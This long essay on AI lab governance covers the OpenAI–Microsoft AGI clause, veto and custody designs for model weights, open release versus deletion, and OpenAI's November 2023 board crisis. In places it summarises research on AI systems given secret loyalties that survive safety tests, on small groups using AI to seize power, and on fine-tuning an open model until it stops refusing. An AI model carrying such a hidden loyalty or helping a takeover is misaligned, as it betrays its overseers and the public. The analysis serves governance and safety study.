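The personal standing of DeepMind's founders may have protected its independence better than any document did, but that protection has also weakened. Capacity's *Hassabis steps back as Google DeepMind CEO in AI shake-up* reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run DeepMind since before the sale, has stepped back as chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, named him and Jeff Dean as the two people most closely associated with DeepMind's scientific identity and wrote that it would now compete without them. It is unclear who would now insist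 on the 2014 agreement, if it still exists.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI tried to keep AGI away from Microsoft, its largest investor. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'* reported in 2023 that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence would not cover that system.

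The clause protected the board from an investor but didn't give researchers the contractual protection from the board that Yudkowsky wanted. OpenAI's alignment researchers had no right to declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, or to object if the board declared it. A board that wanted to publish an AGI could have used the clause to remove Microsoft's commercial claim first.

Only OpenAI could have enforced the AGI clause, and doing so would have been difficult. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to leaving the decision to the board, but he thought the conflict between the nonprofit's mission and Microsoft's profits could lead to a "big dispute". Microsoft could have argued that the system didn't meet the definition of AGI, or cited a narrower definition. A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly treated AGI as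 achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. That figure comes from documents obtained by The Information, not from a published contract.

Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years, so by declaring AGI the board would have been acting against the company whose computers OpenAI needed to run it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the investment had meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he had wanted to be sure of access to the intellectual property, GeekWire reported. The clause was one of the few things OpenAI could threaten to use against Microsoft.

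OpenAI eventually traded away the AGI clause. In June 2025, Microsoft was withholding approval of OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed, according to The Information, as relayed by The Decoder. In October, the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early. Under the main terms that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft's rights to models and products last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

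The companies dropped the clause altogether in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) did not mention AGI when it announced the new terms, but said OpenAI would share its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the clause no longer applied. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) also reported its removal and quoted someone familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

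| Period | Who decided whether AGI existed | What Microsoft would then lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Any right to the AGI system |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Exclusive rights, its revenue share and access to research methods |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, as far as the published terms show |

The bargain made commercial sense for OpenAI, which could now sell through any cloud provider. According to The Irish Times, this would probably allow a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon to go ahead. It is less clear how the bargain benefited humanity, for whom OpenAI had originally reserved AGI. Anyone designing a holder for a veto should expect the same pressure, because a company that needs money will ask the holder to sell it.

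The clause also had an unusually vague trigger. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters and have moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Contracts for buying biotech companies often depend on whether a regulator approves a drug by a certain date. A safety contract could similarly require a new certificate whenever a model breaks into a specified test network without help. This would catch fewer unforeseen dangers, but the parties would have less to argue about.

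Microsoft's licence creates another difficulty for a safety lead because, under the October 2025 terms, it covers model weights, architecture and the code for running and adjusting models. A promise by OpenAI not to use a dangerous model would therefore be incomplete unless it also bound Microsoft. The companies have not published what the "appropriate safety guardrails" are. In April 2026, OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down transfers of its frontier research, except for what Microsoft needed to sell products.

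The same contract placed some limit on open release. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria", which suggests that Microsoft had some say over publication until then. A commercial partner with an exclusive licence has good reason to stop a board from giving the product away, whatever its views on alignment. But the partner can drop the restriction when its business interests change, as Microsoft apparently did.

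OpenAI's nonprofit might once have been able to hold the technology. In 2016 it told the American tax authority that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to a news report by Thalia Beaty (2024) that a blog reposted. But an owner needs people who can examine what it owns. At the Musk trial, Nadella said he had not known of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 (The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*).

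### The promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, were to lead work on controlling AI systems much more capable than humans. OpenAI promised that, over the next four years, the team would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was based only on OpenAI's computing power "to date". If that power grew tenfold, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI also didn't explain whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years.

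Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never came close to its 20 per cent. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

The researchers could hardly have enforced the promise in court. It was a public announcement about OpenAI's budget, and no published contract gave the team a right to any machines. A researcher who had turned down another job because of the promise might have tried to claim damages, but a court would have been very unlikely to order the company to hand over its processors. The chief executive could have told staff to keep the promise, and the nonprofit's board could have insisted on it.

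Musk's donations to OpenAI had a similar weakness. He acknowledged at the trial that no contract set their terms and that he had relied on OpenAI's charter and his understanding of its mission, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). A research team that wants dependable computing power would do better with a prepaid contract under which an outside provider owes the computing power directly to the holder.

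### The danger of giving a small group control

The argument so far has assumed that the alignment researchers would use their control well. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this assumption is dangerous. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and many others, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, so a very small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy.

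They describe three ways AI makes this easier. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The people who build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that survives its safety tests and takes effect once an army or government depends on it. Or a few insiders could have sole access to superhuman abilities in planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use them to gain power step by step.

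An alignment group that owned the weights would be well placed for the last two. It would know the system better than anyone, decide who else could use it and probably be able to remove its restrictions. A contract that removes the board's control leaves one fewer of the few bodies that could notice and stop an abuse. Strict secrecy, which Yudkowsky also demanded, would make abuse harder to detect. If the group's members choose their own successors, nobody else can correct a bad choice.

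Even if the group starts with good intentions, its members might become convinced that a rival is about to build a disastrous system and that only they can prevent it. The more seriously they take the danger, the more easily they may justify using their own system without permission.

Altman testified that OpenAI's founders felt no single person should control AGI, and that they opposed Musk's attempt to control the commercial company (OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026)). According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he said that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract limiting it to that period. When the others asked what would happen to his control after his death, Musk reportedly suggested he might pass it to his children. Altman was Musk's opponent in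 the lawsuit, but anyone who proposes permanent control by a few researchers has to answer the same question about succession.

### Refusing without using

The best answer to the objection is to give the group a right to refuse particular uses of the system but no right to use it. The group's founding documents and the licence could forbid the group to run the model for its own purposes, train it further or license it to anyone else. Its staff would inspect test results and run their own tests on the company's machines, where both sides could see what they did. The company could run the model only for uses the group had approved. Physical custody of the weights would need separate safeguards.

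OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee follows part of this design, since it can halt a release but cannot launch anything. But here the veto holders are directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the group would abuse a system it could run alone, and the same chance for the company's managers. If a harmful use needs both, and their decisions are independent, the chance falls to 0.04 per cent. But if each wrongly refuses one good project in ten, together they block 19 per cent of good projects. The protection is also weaker if the same people influence both sides.

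Hart and Moore's theory also predicts a commercial cost. If neither side can use the model without the other, each gets half of any extra value it creates. In the earlier example, the control method and the new product each cost $40 million and would return $30 million to whoever paid for them, so neither goes ahead on financial grounds. Researchers may do the safety work anyway because they care about it, but investors usually expect a return.

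The group could abuse its right to refuse by threatening to block every release until the company gave it money or adopted its politics. The contract could reduce this danger by requiring written reasons related to safety, ending each refusal after six months unless the group renews it, and letting an independent panel overturn a refusal made in bad faith. The contract should never let the group block a shutdown or an urgent security repair.

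A veto-holder who also trains the model could give it a secret loyalty, so Davidson and his co-authors' argument supports separating the people who build a system from those who approve it, and having others audit both. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's standard, because he wanted the person who understands alignment best to lead the technical work from the beginning.

He also expected a careful project to use its first AGI to stop others from destroying the world. A group that could only refuse would be unable to do this. In his scenario, whoever operated that system would have a lasting veto over everything people later did with advanced AI. He thought a bad decision by them could permanently destroy most of the future's value, so he also required the people in command to be committed to the common good. A contract can't ensure that commitment, but it can avoid giving them sole use of the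 system.

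## Open release and deletion of a model: decisions that cannot be undone

Nobody can reverse an open release, because everyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running, changing and sharing them. The weights can also be small enough to fit on an ordinary memory card. The larger of the two models that OpenAI published in August 2025 takes up 60.8 gibibytes, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). By contrast, a company can reverse most bad decisions about a model. Directors can withdraw a product, rehire a safety lead or rewrite a policy, and a court can sometimes order them to.

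A board that wrongly delays publishing a model for a month loses a month of its benefits but can still publish it later, whereas it cannot take back a model it has wrongly published. Founders therefore have a reason to require wider agreement for publishing a model than for delaying one, even if they think both mistakes are equally likely.

### Arguments over open release

Publishing weights has advantages. Researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't cut them off if they find something embarrassing. Small companies can build products without depending on a large competitor. A clinic can run the model on its own machines instead of sending patient records elsewhere, and OpenAI suggested that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. Wide availability also prevents a few insiders from having sole use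 of a powerful system, an arrangement that Davidson and his co-authors identified as one route to a coup.

The same freedom helps people who want to do harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them, but someone with a copy of the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's model by training it further with rewards for complying. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

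People can support outside scrutiny without wanting to publish weights. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes how its author once opposed openness for fear of speeding up a race between developers. The author now thinks the race is happening anyway and that secrecy mainly keeps the public ignorant, as it did with the Manhattan Project, which the Soviet Union learned more about than Congress did. The essay proposes letting scientists study the latest systems while the weights stay closed. This would allow much of the outside research that open weights would, and competitors would gain little, but a company could still withdraw access from its critics.

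Few people object to publishing a model that can't do serious harm. The two sides start to disagree roughly when a model would enable unskilled people to kill on a large scale or a small group to attack well-defended networks. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is one attempt to define that level. A model meets it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025, so its leading products had already reached the disputed range.

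Above that level, supporters of release can argue that defenders benefit too, and that a monopoly on very capable AI is itself dangerous. The dangers of misuse and monopoly both grow with capability, so a higher test score doesn't show which is worse. Yudkowsky considers an AGI that nobody can yet align a simpler case, because he expects a leak to kill everyone, including the people openness was supposed to protect.

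### OpenAI's founding promise

A company's stated mission can favour release. In its certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, OpenAI promised to open-source technology "for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's attorney general. In 2016 the nonprofit also told the American tax authority that it would share its software under open source licences, according to the Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

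The clause didn't require the directors to publish everything. A director who feared a release could argue that publishing a dangerous system would not be "for the public benefit".

The form named only three directors: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, the nonprofit's president. Under the bylaws, any two could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice. In November 2017, Yudkowsky worried that Musk might sway a majority of the board. If it still had the same three members then, Musk needed to persuade only one of the other two.

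Musk had heard the case against openness by then. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for safety and might make the world more dangerous. Hassabis linked to a blog post which, as Ilya Sutskever summarised it for Musk, argued that AI might improve very suddenly and that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. If so, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build the unsafe kind. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk's lawsuit.

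Sutskever told Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup". Sutskever thought the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, so OpenAI didn't have to share the science. He still favoured sharing everything in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment.

OpenAI (2024) cited this exchange as evidence that Musk knew the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The emails are good evidence of what the founders privately expected. They also suggest that Yudkowsky's description of Musk's views in December 2015 was out of date within weeks, although Musk's one-word reply doesn't show how much of Sutskever's reasoning he accepted. The emails didn't change the certificate, so anyone who relied on the public documents would have expected more openness than the founders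 planned.

When Musk's case came to trial in 2026, his lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology as the charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. The outcome therefore did not settle what "when applicable" required of the board.

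### The decision to publish gpt-oss

In July 2025, about a week before OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model, Altman postponed the release for more safety tests. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes him explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as saying the model "can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not retire it later.

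OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues built dangerous versions of the larger model, because testing only the finished models would have missed what attackers could turn them into. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained one version on biology and web browsing, and another on hacking exercises.

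On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model from China. In the cyber tests, no model completed any of the five simulated attacks on a network without being given part of the solution.

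OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the twelve that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it rejected was to let the model make several attempts at every test and count the best one. OpenAI expected little gain from this. OpenAI could correct a wrong guess later if the product ran on its own servers, but outsiders can keep finding better ways to use a published model for years.

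OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings "contributed to our decision" to publish, but did not name a person who made that decision. As with OpenAI's other models, the decision formally belonged to Altman or his designee unless the Safety and Security Committee stepped in.

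Because OpenAI could do little after publishing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to how much harm it would add beyond what open models already allowed. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the testing and raised that baseline. The comparison probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, because the researchers hadn't given the other models the same dangerous training.

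This reasoning makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one. It works less well for a series of releases. If ten developers each publish a model three points better than the last, open models improve by thirty points, yet each developer can say its own release made little difference.

### Meta's policy under one shareholder

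Meta published the weights of its Llama models. In July 2024, its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would be safer because many people could examine them, and that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, in a letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". According to the Hindustan Times, Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

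Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each and give him about 60 per cent of the votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Meta's policy can therefore become more cautious or more open whenever he changes his mind. A safety lead has to convince only him, but has nobody with more authority to appeal to if he disagrees.

### The unilateralist's curse

A release may go ahead even if most of the people who could authorise it think it unwise. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which several people want the best for everyone and any of them can act alone. Each estimates the value of acting, and the person with the highest estimate acts. That person is also the most likely to have overestimated the value. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in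 Australia in 1859, although many others could have done so and had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N people wrongly favours a harmful action with probability p, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five people and p at 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. If at least three of the five must agree before anyone acts, the chance of the harmful action falls to about 0.9 per cent.

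Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something good. The table assumes that each person also wrongly opposes a safe release with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
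| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Unanimity might suit open release, because a company can correct a mistaken refusal later.

The arithmetic for deletion is the same. If any one of five engineers can delete a model, and each wrongly thinks it necessary with probability 0.1, the chance of a wrongful deletion is 41 per cent. If four such scares occur and the engineers judge each one afresh, the chance rises to 88 per cent. Requiring three of the five to agree lowers the chance over four scares to about 3 per cent.

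These low figures assume that the five people make mistakes independently. If they all take their opinion from the executive who appointed them, they always vote the same way, and the chance of a wrongful release is 10 per cent under every rule in the table. If they follow the executive half the time and judge for themselves otherwise, a three-of-five rule fails about 5 per cent of the time, six times the rate in the table.

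An appointer can do more damage by choosing people who already favour release. If each of five panel members independently has a 0.6 probability of wrongly supporting it, a majority will do so 68 per cent of the time, which makes the panel worse than a single member. A panel meant to restrain a board should therefore have members from different backgrounds, chosen by more than one appointer.

People who can't hold a vote can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone about to act alone should consider why everyone else has held back. In their four-person model, each person should act only if their estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. People can also let an existing institution decide, even if they still disagree with it.

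Even if one company's board is careful, another company can publish a similar model. National laws can have the same weakness, because the most permissive country's rules may determine which models are released to everyone.

Critics reply that defying the majority has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss Daniel Ellsberg, the leaker of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote might have included the public. Ellsberg is a more useful precedent for a safety lead who wants to warn outsiders than for someone who wants to publish or destroy a model, because others can examine a warning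 and reject it.

### Erasing a model to stop its release

Yudkowsky wanted technical leaders to keep disk-erasure measures ready for use against the board. He didn't explain who would have the legal authority to use them, which matters because the weights ordinarily belong to the company.

A board could authorise the safety lead in advance to delete a model if anyone is about to publish it without a completed safety review. If a rogue manager then started an upload, the lead could delete the model under the board's instructions. The directors would have a good defence if stockholders complained about the loss, especially in a company with a public benefit purpose.

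The board could vote to skip the review and publish the model a few days later. A new resolution normally replaces an earlier one, so the vote may end the lead's authority just when Yudkowsky wanted the lead to use it. A patient board could also remove the erasure measures before voting. The measures therefore work best against a hasty board, or against someone who takes control of the company by surprise.

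Founders could give the authority to delete a model a firmer basis by writing it into the charter, which the board can't amend alone. They could also transfer the weights to a separate owner, which would then be deleting its own property. Either arrangement would need an exception for evidence, because a company that faces a lawsuit or an investigation generally has to preserve relevant material.

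A company could sue an employee who deletes a model against orders, both for the loss of its property and for breach of the employee's duty of loyalty. The weights may be worth billions of dollars, so damages could far exceed what the employee could pay. The employee could also be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against computer misuse, which makes it a crime to damage data intentionally and without authorisation.

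Permission to use a system may be no defence for deleting what is on it. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted more than 600 of his employer's files before leaving. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court held that his job hadn't authorised him to do that damage. Thomas acted from a grievance. A safety lead would have a better motive, but American courts rarely excuse a crime as necessary if the defendant had a lawful alternative. Prosecutors would ask why the lead hadn't first gone to a regulator or a judge.

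The unilateralist's curse gives a second reason for caution, because a lead who erases a model alone may be the only person on the project who has misjudged it. If Yudkowsky is right about the stakes, a lead might accept prison to prevent a release, but a project that depends on this doesn't have what he calls trustworthy command.

### Copies and retraining

Deletion also works only if it removes every copy. A developer may keep backups, store versions from different stages of training and run the same model in several data centres. Partners may have copies too; Microsoft's licence, for example, covers OpenAI's weights. The board can still publish any copy the lead misses, and if a thief already has one, deleting the rest leaves only the thief with the model.

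Even a complete deletion may only delay the company. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours of processor time to train gpt-oss-120b. With 10,000 of the same processors and the original code and data, it could repeat the run in about nine days. A frontier model would take much longer to retrain. Deleting the code and data too would lengthen the delay, but the engineers would still remember much of what they had done.

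Deletion is easier to undo than open release, provided the company keeps what it needs to retrain the model. A safety lead could therefore use deletion to gain time for a court or a new board to act. Nine days might be enough to get an emergency injunction, if someone with the right to sue already knew about the plan.

### Shared custody

A company can also prevent any one person from copying or publishing the weights by encrypting them and dividing control of the key among several custodians. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in 1979. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian knows one other point on the line. Any two custodians can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone fits every possible key. By using a suitable curve instead of a line, the company can require three or more custodians.

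Some developers say that access to model weights can require approval from more than one person. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that two people had to authorise access to weights and that it was limiting how fast data could leave its systems. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, could require several approvals.

Requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights protects mainly against thieves and disloyal employees. If both approvers work for the company, the board can tell them to approve a release, or replace them. Custodians of the weights can restrain the board only if enough of them are people it can't dismiss, such as representatives of a separate owner, and a contract forbids the company to bypass them. If three of five custodians must agree and the board appoints only two, the board needs the agreement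 of at least one outsider to access the stored weights.

Shared custody of the key protects the weights less while the model is in use, because the machines that run it need the weights decrypted. The company would have to require joint approval on those machines too, so that no administrator could copy the weights or change the controls alone. It also has to plan for custodians who die or lose their part of the key, or it could lose the model by accident. Staff should be able to switch the model off without any custodian's approval.

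## When staff and investors defeat the board: OpenAI in November 2023

Even when no charter or divided key prevents it from acting, a board can fail to carry out a decision it has the right to make. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees and investors forced them to reinstate him five days later, although the company's rules gave neither group a say in the decision. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

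### The five days

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any member without warning. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left. At the request of the three outside directors, he compiled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Sutskever described these preparations under oath in October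 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony.

On Friday 17 November the four directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). They said in a public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned the same day, and so did three senior researchers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

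By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drafting papers for a new company that could hire OpenAI's employees, according to internal documents shown at the Musk v. Altman trial (Luciano-Adams 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The public did not hear of the plan until Monday. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI (Courthouse News).

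According to Sutskever, the directors spoke with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would run OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were more favourable. He said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he could not name them.

Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate their return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch, as the company's third chief executive in three days. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

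On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab at the company. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 of 700 employees, while other accounts give 745 of 770. The employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said Microsoft had promised positions for everyone. They also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety.

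Sutskever also signed. He testified at the trial that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his change of sides "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

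### Who chose the new directors

Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one, but the trial showed how much Microsoft had influenced the choice. Nadella objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in 2024. According to GeekWire, Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

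The board could not easily ignore Satya Nadella while OpenAI's staff had an open job offer from Microsoft. Musk's lawyers pointed out that some of the departed directors had known about AI safety and governance. Nadella replied that he had proposed mostly business leaders for the new board because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". He was focused on keeping OpenAI from falling apart. A board chosen for that reason could be better at keeping staff and investors calm, but less able to judge a safety objection.

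### Why the board lost

Poor preparation explains part of the defeat. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He believed what she told him and said it didn't occur to him to check it with the other people involved. He also misjudged the staff. He denied a newspaper report that he had expected them to cheer, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

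Sutskever had changed sides, still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had reasons to describe the dismissal as a mistake. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events, reached a similar view of the process. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the earlier directors had acted without a full inquiry, had not warned important partners or let Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

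The review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board. It found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding doesn't establish that he had been candid. Bloomberg reported that Murati, in video testimony for the trial, said he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. His dismissal put the sale at risk, and the sale went ahead after he returned. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, said employees wanted him back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". OpenAI had moved its staff from the nonprofit to the business, so few people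 inside had a personal reason to side with the nonprofit.

The timing and the incentives fit this explanation, but they don't show what any employee was thinking. Moving to Microsoft might not have cost the staff much. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that hiring Altman, his team and OpenAI's employees could have cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion. If that figure is right and covered all 770 people, it comes to more than $30 million each.

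The best evidence of loyalty to Altman is that Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The letter is weaker evidence. Its signers included Murati, who had supplied most of the material against Altman, and Sutskever, who had wanted him dismissed. Some people evidently signed to save the company. Others may have signed because nearly everyone around them had, or out of the fear of retaliation that Toner described.

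OpenAI also depended on one investor, Microsoft, for computing power. Microsoft had built OpenAI's supercomputers and held a licence to its technology. The nonprofit had reported only about $19 million in assets for 2022, so it couldn't have replaced Microsoft or matched its job offers. Sutskever said of the company's general position, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer" (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

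In her testimony, Toner connected this dependence to the board's decision. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the mission, because it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. She may prefer this account to one that blames the board's mistakes, but it fits the order of events. The directors were still resisting on Sunday and gave way after the offer and the letter.

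Staff could carry out their threat to quit within days because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them. Without that offer, however angry they were, they would have had to find hundreds of jobs or raise billions of dollars for a new company. Better preparation by the board might have reduced the anger, and a different chief executive might have inspired less loyalty.

### A threat that the company must survive

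A board can credibly threaten to act only if the company would survive. Suppose the directors believed that OpenAI would serve its mission 1.5 times as well without Altman, and valued the company in proportion to the staff who remained. Dismissing him then made sense if at least two-thirds of the staff stayed. If only 5 per cent stayed, OpenAI would have had to serve its mission 20 times as well without him.

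The threat could still be credible if the directors preferred a ruined company to one run by the wrong person. Toner came close to that position. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner answered with "something to the effect of that it is consistent". Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but his answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No'".

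Microsoft's offer weakened even Toner's argument. If OpenAI had collapsed because its staff moved to Microsoft, the same people would have kept building similar systems on Microsoft's computers. The nonprofit would have lost control over the work without stopping it.

| Party | What it could do without an agreement | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Keep Shear and try to rebuild | Nearly all the staff, and its influence over their work |
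| Altman and Brockman | Run a lab at Microsoft | OpenAI's products, name and independence |
| Employees | Follow them to Microsoft | Their OpenAI shares, unless Microsoft replaced the value |
| Microsoft | Hire the staff and keep using its licence | Billions of dollars in pay, and time |

Microsoft depended on OpenAI for much of its AI development, so it preferred Altman's return to the expense of hiring OpenAI's staff. But it could accept either outcome, unlike the board, which had the strongest legal right but the worst alternative.

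### Whether a safety lead would have fared better

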